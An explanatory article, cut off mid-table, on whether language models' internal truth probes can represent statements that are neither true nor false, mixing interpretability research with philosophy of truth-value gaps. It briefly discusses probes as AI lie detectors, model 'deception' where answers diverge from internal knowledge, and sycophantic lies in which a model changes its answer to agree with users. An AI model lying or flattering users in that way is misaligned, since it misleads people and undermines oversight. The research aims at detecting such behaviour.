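# How language models internally represent statements that lack a truth value

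## How a model's internal states are read for truth

Language models learn many facts while learning to predict text, and researchers have looked inside them for signs of which statements they represent as true. Most of this research sorts statements into true and false, but some sentences seem to be neither. The textbook case is "The present king of France is bald", since France has no king. Philosophers call this lack of a truth value a truth-value gap. Other candidates are claims about characters in novels, borderline cases of vague words like "bald", and odd combinations such as "The number seven is asleep".

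Whether language models represent such sentences differently from ordinary falsehoods has some practical importance. Developers hope to build lie detectors for AI with the tools researchers use to study truth, and most of those tools are trained only on true and false examples.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using the tokens before it, so in "The king of France is bald", the numbers for "bald" depend on "king" and "France". The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the last layer to compute how probable each possible next token is.

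The main model examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A sentence of eight tokens therefore produces 256 hidden states, or about a million numbers, and researchers have to decide which of these states to examine.

Most studies read the hidden state at the final token, usually the full stop. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only there has the model processed the whole sentence. The choice also has some experimental support. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, followed by the words "This statement is:". They then replaced the model's hidden states, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Swaps at the name of the city pushed the output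 towards "TRUE", as expected. Swaps at the last word of the claim and its full stop did too, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there.

### Linear probes and the mean-difference method

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input. To build one, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs them through the model, saves one hidden state for each, and fits the classifier to predict the labels. Fitting the probe does not change the language model.

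A linear probe is a very simple classifier. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers use such a simple probe because a more powerful one might learn to work out the answer by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. The probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, so the weights can be pictured as a direction in the space of hidden states. If true and false statements separate along this direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

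The most common way to find the weights is logistic regression, which adjusts them until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The mean-difference probe needs no such fitting. Its weights are the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average hidden state of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark favour this method because logistic regression can choose a direction that differs from the truth direction in order to avoid interference from an unrelated feature of the text.

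An example with invented numbers shows the procedure. Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that six training statements landed here:

| Statement | Label | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 1) | 13 |
| Madrid is in Spain | true | (5, 3) | 18 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (3, 2) | 11 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Madrid is in Peru | false | (2, 0) | 6 |
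| Cairo is in Norway | false | (1, 2) | 5 |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (3, 1). Projecting a statement on this direction means multiplying its first number by 3 and its second by 1, then adding the results. (A strict projection also divides by the direction's length, but that rescales every score equally and changes no labels.) The true statements have an average score of 14 and the false ones 4, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 9. A new statement, "Rome is in Italy", at (4, 3), scores 15, so the probe labels it true. "Rome is in Chile", at (1, 0), scores 3, so the probe labels it false.

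If "The present king of France is bald" lands at (2, 6), well away from everything in the table, its score is 3 × 2 + 6 = 12. That is above 9, so the probe labels it true. At (2, 1), the score would be 7 and the label false. Every pair of numbers has a score, so the probe cannot leave a statement unlabelled. Many probes also use the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to convert the distance from the threshold into a figure between 0 and 1. The distance here is 3, which gives 0.95, and a reader could mistake that for 95% confidence that the king is bald. Real probes behave in much the same way. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) found that a mean-difference probe placed statements labelled "neither" among the confidently true and the confidently false.

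### What the early experiments showed

Marks and Tegmark did much to establish the idea of a truth direction with their study of three sizes of LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta. They wrote most of their statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y". They added negated versions and, for the cities, statements joined with "and" or "or".

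High accuracy on one such dataset is weak evidence, since a probe may rely on anything that correlates with truth in that dataset. Testing whether the probe transfers to statements on a different topic is more informative. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were merely detecting how probable a piece of text is. True statements about cities tend to be more probable than false ones, but not when the statements are negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of negated statements like this one.

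A recent re-analysis, Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), mostly supports the transfer result. Garg trained classifiers on the wording of the statements alone, with no access to the model. These reached 97 to 99% accuracy on the number comparisons, so a probe's success within those datasets is very weak evidence about the model. But when classifiers trained on the number comparisons were tested on Spanish translations, their accuracy fell to 49%, about the level of guessing, while the published probes reached 97%. Even the probes did badly on other transfers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements labelled only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly, so its labels were almost perfectly reversed.

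Marks and Tegmark then intervened in the model's computation. They gave it two labelled Spanish translations and a third without a label, and measured how strongly it favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE" as the next word. They then added the truth direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement, a technique called steering, and measured again. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mean-difference direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85. Subtracting the direction from true statements scored 0.97. Logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although its probes classified the translations about equally well.

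The mean-difference direction computed from likely and unlikely text also steered the model rather well, at 0.70 and 0.54, even though it is a poor guide to truth in general. This may be because truth and probability are so closely correlated (0.95) in the plain Spanish translations. If so, part of the effect of the truth directions could also come from probability.

The study's most important feature for sentences with a truth-value gap is its choice of data. Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that were "simple, uncontroversial, and unambiguous", so that failures of knowledge would not confuse the results. They deleted Spanish words with more than one good translation. From CommonClaim, whose statements people had labelled true, false or neither, they kept only those that the labellers agreed were true or false. This was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded gaps by design, and a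 direction computed from such data carries no information about where statements with a gap should fall. Servedio et al. (2025) criticize this line of research more broadly for synthetic datasets that are often unrealistic.

Later work suggests that the truth direction varies with layer, prompt and task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi tested probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe for simple statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 on, but between layers 4 and 10 it labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. It handled both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes carry over to statements joined by "and" or "or", while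 *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that they often fail to transfer between question-answering datasets.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) may reconcile these findings. It proposes that a model can contain both general and narrow truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them. The paper's probes transferred well among five kinds of truth but almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. So a probe may fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists, because its training data were too narrow to find it.

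### What a model answers, what a probe can read, and what the model uses

A model might reply "false" when asked whether the present king of France is bald. Its hidden state for that claim could still differ from its hidden state for an ordinary falsehood, and that difference might not affect its reply. An experiment can settle one of these points and leave the other two open.

A probe on a model's hidden states can be right more often than the model's answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the two in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now very old models. On CREAK, a set of true and false assertions, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, while a probe was right 71.0% of the time. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap was under one percentage point.

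Liu and colleagues found that "lying" seldom describes a model that answers wrongly when the right answer seems to be inside it. They reserved "deception" for cases where the model's answer was confidently wrong and the probe was confidently right. These cases were common only on the CREAK dataset, where the probes also made many errors. On the other datasets, the model typically gave a confident answer while the probe was unsure, or the two did well on different questions. Combining them worked better than the probe alone in four of six tests. The comparison also somewhat favored the probes, because they had training examples and the models had none. After further training on questions and answers, GPT2-XL's own answers were more accurate than the probes on two of the three datasets.

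More recent evidence also suggests that hidden states may add only a little to the information in the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures the gain with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Adding hidden states to signals from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. The smallest gains came on a task where the output signals were already close to perfect, which left little room for improvement.

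Showing that a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention, and even a good probe may fail this test. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a variable can be readable in a model's hidden states without influencing its output. Ying and colleagues found something similar when they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions. Steering along most of the narrow truth directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, but steering along the general direction, which read truth well across all their datasets, slightly reduced it.

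In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a truth probe relies on with those that affect the model's answers. They used a probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and told the model to give wrong answers about factual statements. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into simpler components called features, they identified which features the probe weighted most and which most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features, but shifted the probe's reading far more than removing the shared features did. So even if a probe accurately picked out statements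 that lack a truth value, that alone would not show that the model treats them differently from false statements when it answers.

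## What it means for a statement to be neither true nor false

Researchers have to decide which statements lack a truth value before they can look for representations of such statements inside a language model. Philosophers have disagreed about this for centuries, and some argue that every statement is either true or false.

### Bivalence and truth-value gaps

Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. A question makes no claim, so "Is Paris in France?" is not an exception, even though it is neither true nor false. In *Bivalence and the Challenge of Truth-value Gaps*, Marques (2003) therefore applies the principle only to utterances used to say that something is the case. A counterexample would have to make a claim and still be neither true nor false. "The present king of France is bald" looks like a good candidate, since it would be true or false if France had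 a king.

It is easy to confuse a gap with four other things.

"Paris is in Japan" is false, and its negation, "Paris is not in Japan", is true. But "The present king of France is not bald" seems no more true than "The present king of France is bald", because both appear to be about a man who does not exist.

Dorr, in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares two questions that most people would not want to answer with "yes" or "no": whether there is intelligent life on other planets in our galaxy, and whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". People hesitate over the planets because they lack information, but Dorr argues that someone who knew every relevant fact would still hesitate over the glass. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of bivalence for vague language, instead holds that borderline cases involve a special kind of unavoidable ignorance.

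An ambiguous sentence is true or false once the reader settles on a meaning. "Anna is at the bank" may be true if "bank" means a riverbank and false if it means a financial institution.

**Nonsense.** "Seven the asleep of" makes no claim. "The number seven is asleep" is harder to classify because it is grammatical and all its words are familiar. In *Truth-Value Gaps and Meaning*, McGinn counts Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as meaningful but without a truth value, like the sentence about the king. Other philosophers would call it meaningless.

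A language model could reasonably answer "I can't say" to the unknown, ambiguous and nonsensical examples, so that answer is poor evidence that the model represents a statement as neither true nor false.

### Two meanings of "not"

If every statement is true or false, then "not true" and "false" amount to the same thing. With gaps they come apart: a gap is not true, but it is not false either. This makes the word "not" ambiguous between two operations, which Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, call choice negation and exclusion negation:

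| A | Not A (choice negation) | It is not true that A (exclusion negation) |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | false |
| gap | gap | true |
| false | true | true |

If a statement is neither true nor false, its choice negation is also neither, but its exclusion negation is true. Choice negation is the natural reading of "The present king of France is not bald", which suggests that there is a king and he has hair. Exclusion negation fits a remark like "It's not true that the king of France is bald, because there is no king of France".

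In 1938, the Russian logician Dmitri Bochvar distinguished three ways of denying a statement A that is meaningless, his term for the third value. In the translation, *Two Papers on Partial Predicate Calculus* (Bochvar, 1972), "not A" is also meaningless. "A is false" is false, because A is meaningless rather than false. "A is not valid", where "valid" means true, is true. In everyday conversation, people might use any of the three to say the same thing.

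Linguists disagree about whether the word "not" has two meanings. In *Presupposition and Negation*, Seuren (1988) defends the idea against the objection that no known language has a separate word for each. Seuren replies that the meanings are closely related and that the surrounding conversation makes clear which one is meant. In *Presupposition, negation and trivalence*, Seuren also proposes three truth values: true, "minimally false" for ordinary falsehoods, and "radically false" for statements that take something untrue for granted. On this view, the sentence about the king is radically false.

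These distinctions affect how researchers should question a model. The right answer to "Is it true that the present king of France is bald?" is "no" whether the statement is false or a gap. Asking "Is it false that the present king of France is bald?" separates the two, because the right answer is "yes" if the statement is false and "no" if it is a gap. A model that tends to say "no" to everything would also answer "no" both times, so researchers would need to ask the same pair of questions about ordinary true and false statements. Asking the model to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE" gives it no way to express a gap.

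### Three logics that allow gaps

People also combine statements with words like "and" and "or", so a theory of gaps has to cover compounds in which only some of the parts have a truth value. There are many such theories, and three influential ones make clearly different predictions.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene developed **strong Kleene logic** to reason about computations that never produce an output. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* explains, it can be written with 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for neither. "Or" takes the larger of two values, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. A compound statement therefore has a truth value whenever the parts that have one are enough to determine it.

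**Weak Kleene logic** has the same tables as Bochvar's logic for ordinary "not", "and" and "or". If any part of a compound statement is a gap, the whole statement is a gap. *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* (Aldini, Mezzina and colleagues, 2026) compares how Kleene's strong tables and Bochvar's tables handle errors in computing. An undefined result in one branch of a program need not stop the overall evaluation under Kleene's strong tables, but under Bochvar's the error is "infectious" and makes the whole evaluation fail.

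The two logics agree with ordinary logic when both parts are true or false. They differ from each other only when a gap meets a truth or a falsehood:

| A | B | A or B, strong | A or B, weak | A and B, strong | A and B, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap | true | true | gap | gap | gap |
| gap | false | gap | gap | false | gap |
| gap | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |

**Supervaluation** works differently. van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, developed it for statements containing names that refer to nothing, such as "Pegasus has a white hind leg". Van Fraassen could not find a single plausible reason to call this statement true or to call it false. The method has three steps:

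1. Leave the simple statements that already have a truth value as they are.
2. Give every other simple statement an arbitrary truth value, and work out the compounds by the ordinary rules. Repeat this for every possible way of filling the gaps.
3. Call a statement true if it comes out true every time, and false if it comes out false every time. Otherwise it is a gap.

With only one gap to fill, there are two possible fillings:

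| Statement | Filling 1 | Filling 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus has a white hind leg | true | false | gap |
| Pegasus does not have a white hind leg | false | true | gap |
| Pegasus has a white hind leg or does not | true | true | true |
| Pegasus has a white hind leg and does not | false | false | false |

This method is attractive because it allows truth-value gaps while keeping the theorems of classical logic. Van Fraassen was responding to an assumption among logicians that a language with such gaps must have a very unusual logic.

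Van Fraassen also accepted that some statements with empty names have a truth value. For example, "The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus" is true, although there is no Zeus.

### Two compounds that separate the three logics

Consider "The king of France is bald, or two plus two is four", and assume that the part about the king is a gap.

- In strong Kleene logic, the larger of ½ and 1 is 1, so the compound is true.
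- In weak Kleene logic, the gap spreads and the compound is a gap.
- Under supervaluation, the arithmetic makes the compound true however the gap is filled, so it is true.

This example separates weak Kleene logic from the other two. Those two differ on "The king of France is bald, or he is not bald", where "not" is choice negation. This sentence has the form "A or not A", which logicians call the law of excluded middle.

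- In strong Kleene logic, "not A" is 1 − ½, which is ½. The larger of ½ and ½ is still ½, so the compound is a gap.
- In weak Kleene logic, it is a gap again.
- Under supervaluation, one half is true and the other false in every filling, so the compound is true.

| Compound | Strong Kleene | Weak Kleene | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king is bald, or 2 + 2 = 4 | true | gap | true |
| The king is bald, or he is not bald | gap | gap | true |

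The second compound's truth value depends on which kind of negation it uses. If its last part meant "or it is not true that he is bald", that part would be true, and so would the whole compound under strong Kleene logic.

Each logic gives up some property of classical logic. Neither Kleene logic guarantees the law of excluded middle. Bochvar showed that in his system no formula built only from the ordinary connectives is true in every case, because each becomes meaningless when any of its parts is. Supervaluation keeps the law, but it makes "A or not A" true even when neither half is true. It also allows the truth value of a compound to depend on more than the truth values of its parts. When A is a gap, "A or A" and "A or not A" both join two gaps with "or", but only "A or not A" is true, while "A or A" is a gap.

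Researchers could test which of these approaches a language model follows by training a probe to sort simple statements into true, false and gap, and then applying it to the two compounds. If the model followed strong Kleene logic, the probe should label the compound with the arithmetic true and the other a gap. It should label both as gaps if the model followed weak Kleene logic, and both as true if the model followed supervaluation. A model that followed supervaluation would also have to represent how the parts of a compound are related, since knowing that both parts are gaps is not enough.

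A match would still be weak evidence, because simpler mechanisms can produce the same patterns. A probe that only responds to the words "king of France" would label both compounds as gaps, just as weak Kleene logic does. Researchers could check for this with sentences like "France no longer has a king", which uses similar words but is true. A model trained on many uses of "either X or not X" as a truism might represent all such sentences as true without anything like van Fraassen's method. Researchers could check for this by rewording the compound so that it no longer resembles a familiar truism.

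### The argument that gaps lead to contradiction

These logics would be of little use here if the idea of a gap made no sense, as Williamson argued in the 1990s. Marques examines his argument premise by premise and notes that the philosophers Michael Dummett, Charles Travis and Paul Horwich have made similar ones.

It starts from two principles about truth and falsity:

- (T) "A" is true if and only if A.
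- (F) "A" is false if and only if not A.

For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and false if and only if snow is not white. Williamson traces these principles to Aristotle, and most people would probably find them obvious. The argument then goes as follows:

1. "A" says that something is the case.
2. Suppose that "A" is a gap. Then it is not the case that "A" is true or "A" is false.
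3. By (T), we can replace "'A' is true" with A. By (F), we can replace "'A' is false" with not A. So it is not the case that A or not A.
4. When an "or" statement fails, both of its halves fail. So not A, and not not A.

The last line is a contradiction because it combines "not A" with its negation. If the other steps are sound, the supposition that "A" is neither true nor false must be wrong.

Williamson uses himself as a borderline case in the example "TW is thin". If this statement were neither true nor false, then TW would not be thin, and it would also not be the case that TW is not thin.

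The argument is powerful because it assumes little. Marques points out that its steps are valid even in intuitionistic logic, whose supporters do not accept that every statement is either true or false. They can decline to endorse bivalence in general, but they cannot claim that a particular statement is an exception. The argument also does not depend on vagueness, so it applies equally to statements about nonexistent kings and fictional characters.

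The consequences for vagueness are especially strange. Wright (1995), writing as a critic in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, explains that one could go on to argue that there are no borderline cases, if a borderline case is one where neither a statement nor its negation is true. Williamson prefers to say that borderline cases exist but are a matter of ignorance, so "TW is thin" is true or false, but nobody can find out which. Iacona, in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing*, quotes Williamson's summary that either classical logic fails, the principle linking truth to the facts fails, or vagueness is a matter of knowledge. Iacona argues that there is another possibility, in which classical logic and the principle both hold and vagueness is not a kind of ignorance.

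### Replies to the argument

**Restricting the principles about truth.** Pelletier and Stainton argue that (T) is wrong for gaps. If A is a gap, then "'A' is true" is false, so the two sides of (T) have different values. They accept that if "A" is true, then A, but reject the converse, that if A, then "A" is true. The argument needs both.

In strong Kleene logic, the argument fails at the step from line 2 to line 3. Line 2 is true, because "A" is neither true nor false. Line 3 is the negation of "A or not A", which lacks a truth value, so line 3 lacks one too. The step is invalid because it goes from a truth to something that is not true.

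Williamson replied by asking what more it could take for "TW is thin" to be true than for TW to be thin. Pelletier and Stainton answer with the sentence "John isn't strong enough", which on its own is neither true nor false because it leaves open what John isn't strong enough for. "Thin" might be similar, since it depends on a comparison group and on the speaker's purposes. TW could then be thin by the standards of a particular conversation without the sentence itself being true. Pelletier and Stainton do not insist that vague words work this way. They only need the view to be coherent, since Williamson's argument is supposed to show that denying bivalence is absurd.

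Marques is not persuaded by attempts to restrict the principles. Explaining what a sentence says already involves explaining when it would be true and when it would be false, so someone who gives up (T) and (F) for a sentence has little reason to think it says anything. She accepts that some sentences are neither true nor false, but concludes that they fail line 1. Someone who says "This dagger is sharp" when there is no dagger has made no claim, and bivalence covers only claims. "TW is thin" is different because it says something about a real person. On this view, the sentence about the king lacks a truth value but is not an exception to bivalence.

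The philosopher Mark Richard has suggested that denying a statement is different from asserting its negation. Someone who thinks A is neither true nor false can therefore reject both A and "not A" without contradiction, because they have asserted neither. Holliday (2024), in *Vagueness and the Connectives*, builds a similar distinction into a formal system, in which one can reject a statement without accepting its negation, or take no position on it. An intuitionist, for example, might reject an instance of "A or not A" but would never accept its negation, because that negation is a contradiction.

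Marques objects that people who believe in gaps should be willing to assert that gaps exist, and should then accept whatever follows. This seems right about anyone who asserts line 2. People who only reject both A and "not A" can avoid the contradiction, but they cannot also assert that A is neither true nor false unless they block the argument some other way.

The distinction between rejecting a statement and accepting its negation helps interpret a language model, even if it does not fully answer Williamson. A model might give "TRUE" a low probability because it rejects a statement, without representing the negation as true. An experiment that only compares the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" would not detect this.

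**Reinterpreting "not".** Pelletier and Stainton also discuss a version of the argument in which denying bivalence means claiming that neither A nor its negation is true. With exclusion negation, someone who says A is a gap doesn't have to claim this, because "It is not true that A" is then true. Williamson replied that this kind of negation fits vagueness badly, because it can also be unclear where the borderline cases begin. Marques objects that a related proposal by the logician JC Beall is circular, because it explains this negation in terms of gaps and gaps in terms of this negation.

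Some philosophers describe a borderline statement as neither definitely true nor definitely false. This avoids the contradiction, but Marques argues that it is hard to say what "definitely" means. If it means that someone could know the answer, then the supposed gap between true and false is just ignorance of which one the statement is.

A more direct argument for bivalence starts from the premise that either A or not A. If A, then "A" is true, and if not A, then "A" is false, so "A" is either true or false. Rumfitt, in *Bivalence and Determinacy*, shows that this argument depends on excluded middle and on reasoning separately from each case. The two Kleene logics do not guarantee excluded middle. Supervaluation does, but it allows "A or not A" to be true when neither half is true, so reasoning from separate cases fails. Rumfitt adds that even if both steps are accepted, the argument applies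 only to statements that "say one thing". It would not apply to ambiguous statements, for example.

Rejecting bivalence may not be enough to separate gaps from ignorance. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, gives an argument for ignorance that does not mention truth. Either TW, who is borderline thin, is thin or he is not. We do not know that he is thin, and we do not know that he is not, so there is something we do not know. The first premise holds under supervaluation, so supervaluationists need another reason to deny that borderline cases involve ignorance.

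On balance, the argument does not show that truth-value gaps are impossible. Pelletier and Stainton identify a coherent way to avoid its conclusion, and strong Kleene logic makes it precise. But anyone who accepts gaps must either give up a seemingly obvious principle about truth or find another way to block the argument. So some philosophers reasonably prefer bivalence, even for sentences that do not look true or false.

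### Philosophers disagree about each kind of statement

Philosophers disagree about every kind of statement that might lack a truth value. Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson held that a sentence like the one about the king is neither true nor false, while Bertrand Russell analysed it as a false claim that such a king exists. Frege's view extends to names from fiction, but David Lewis read many sentences about fictional characters as short for claims about what happens in the story, which can be true.

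Michael Tye and others have proposed a third truth value for vague statements, a view that Timothy Williamson opposes. The linguist Manuel Križ treats a plural claim that holds only in part as neither true nor false, whereas Moshe Bar-Lev explains such claims using only two truth values. Ofra Magidor argues against the view that category errors, such as "The number seven is asleep", lack a truth value. On Saul Kripke's influential theory, "This sentence is false" is neither true nor false, while Graham Priest has argued that it is both.

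| Kind of statement | Example | Neither true nor false | Another verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed presupposition | The present king of France is bald | Frege, Strawson | False (Russell); "radically false" (Seuren) |
| Fiction | Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street | Frege | True, read as a claim about the stories (Lewis) |
| Vagueness | "This man is bald", said of a borderline case | Tye | True or false, but unknowable (Williamson) |
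| Partly true plural | "The books are in Dutch", when half of them are | Križ | False as usually understood (Bar-Lev) |
| Category error | The number seven is asleep | McGinn | False (Magidor) |
| Self-reference | This sentence is false | Kripke | Both true and false (Priest) |

Labeling any of these examples "neither" therefore assumes one side of a dispute. If a probe classifies the sentence about the king as false, researchers using that label will count this as an error, although Russell would have considered it correct. They might also use "neither" for borderline cases of baldness, where the main rival view is that the statement has a truth value nobody can know. A model's representations could fit Frege's view of the king and Williamson's view of baldness, so a single accuracy figure for all the "neither" statements would not show how the model represents each kind.

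## Why a single true-false scale has no place for a gap

A binary probe gives each statement one number, and researchers read a high number as "true" and a low one as "false". Both readings are wrong for a gap, which is a statement that is neither true nor false. The reading a gap gets can depend on how researchers trained the probe, and may have little to do with how the language model represents the statement.

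### What binary training assumes

A probe estimates the probability p(A) that a statement A is true. Treating 1 − p(A) as the probability that A is false assumes bivalence, because the two probabilities add up to 1, leaving none for a third possibility.

Datasets with negations are also built on the assumption that the labels of a statement and its negation add up to 1. For example, "Paris is in Japan" has the label 0 and "Paris is not in Japan" has the label 1. A probe that fits these data well will give such pairs scores that add up to about 1. Gaps break this rule. If "not" expresses choice negation, neither "The present king of France is bald" nor "The present king of France is not bald" is true, so both should score 0.

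A probe could give this answer, since it scores the two sentences separately, but it can't learn to do so from true and false examples alone. In a dataset without gaps, the true statements are exactly those that are not false, so a probe may learn to detect either property. A probe that detects truth will give a gap a low score, and one that detects the absence of falsity will give it a high score. Both would do equally well on any test made up only of true and false statements.

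Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann describe a broader version of this problem in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and many other properties coincide with truth on those statements. A probe might detect "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or "true or ambiguous" instead of truth alone. Better data can rule out some of these. But to rule out "true or a gap", researchers would need examples labelled as gaps, and philosophers disagree about which statements are gaps.

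Levinstein and Herrmann also showed that the problem arises in practice. They rebuilt an earlier study's probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B, training them on mostly affirmative statements. The probes did well on new topics, but five out of six did worse than chance on negated statements. Adding 550 labelled negations to the training data did not help much.

### A training method that penalizes gaps

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, is now mainly of historical interest, but it states the assumptions of binary training in an unusually explicit form. It has four steps:

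1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer.
2. Run both through the language model and save their hidden states.
3. Subtract the average "yes" state from every "yes" state, and do the same for "no", so that the probe cannot simply detect which answer it is looking at.
4. Choose the probe's weights so that the scores of each pair are consistent and confident.

The last step minimizes a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the pairs. For a statement A and its negation, the loss is:

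[p(A) − (1 − p(not A))]² + min(p(A), p(not A))²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither score is close to 0. Here is what different pairs of scores cost:

| p(A) | p(not A) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
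| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The right answer for a gap, (0, 0), has the highest loss in the table, while a confident verdict in either direction has a loss of zero. If the probe gives A and its negation the same score, the lowest possible loss is 0.20, when both scores are 0.4. Even then, raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount reduces the loss, so the method pushes the probe toward a verdict even when the statement has no truth value.

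This pressure is limited because the probe uses the same weights for every pair, so it cannot set each pair's score separately. If gaps are rare in the training data, the ordinary pairs will largely determine the weights, and the gaps will get whatever scores those weights produce.

The method would also hide a gap if the probe did find one. To answer a question, it averages p(A) and 1 − p(not A), so a gap, (0, 0), and complete uncertainty, (0.5, 0.5), both give 0.5. Burns and colleagues leave questions without clear-cut answers to future work. They describe the second term of the loss as the law of excluded middle, but they explain that law as "every statement must be either true or false", which is bivalence. The two principles differ, since supervaluation keeps excluded middle and rejects bivalence.

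On ten datasets, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. But in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, it failed on simple statements and their negations. Linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004, so they were almost perfectly consistent, but their accuracy was 53 to 56%, close to guessing. Some nonlinear probes had only learned to detect the word "not".

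Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency alone cannot identify truth. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that after the method removes the most prominent difference between the two statements in a pair, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Detectors have improved since then, but Cooney's *Did you lie?* (2026) still concludes that they cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

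### Why a score near the middle is ambiguous

A probe could give a statement a score of about 0.5 for at least three reasons, so the score alone does not show that the statement is neither true nor false.

A score halfway between true and false could mean that the model represents the statement as a gap, or that it does not know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", which is true or false although no model could know which. A model that is completely unsure should give this statement and its negation equal support, so both would score about 0.5. Adding a third label does not automatically solve this problem. The probes in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had one, but it marked claims that a text leaves open, which is closer to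 ignorance than to a gap.

The third possibility is that the probe is weak. A truth direction found with statements about cities may not separate true from false statements about kings, so every sentence about a king could score near the middle. Researchers can check this with clear cases of the same form, such as "The present king of Norway is a man" and "The present king of Norway is a woman". If these also score about 0.5, the score for the king of France is little evidence of how the model represents that sentence.

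An extreme score is not reliable evidence of certainty. In contrast-consistent search, scores of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation give a loss of 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart even if the language model is unsure.

### Truth and polarity

Negated statements can also score near the middle, or on the wrong side of it, although they are plainly true or false. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why. They distinguish two directions. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements score higher than false ones, whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, this holds only for affirmative statements, and the order is reversed for negated ones. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as:

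μ + τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. This gives four cases:

| Statement | τ | s | Approximate hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | μ + t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | μ − t_G − t_P |
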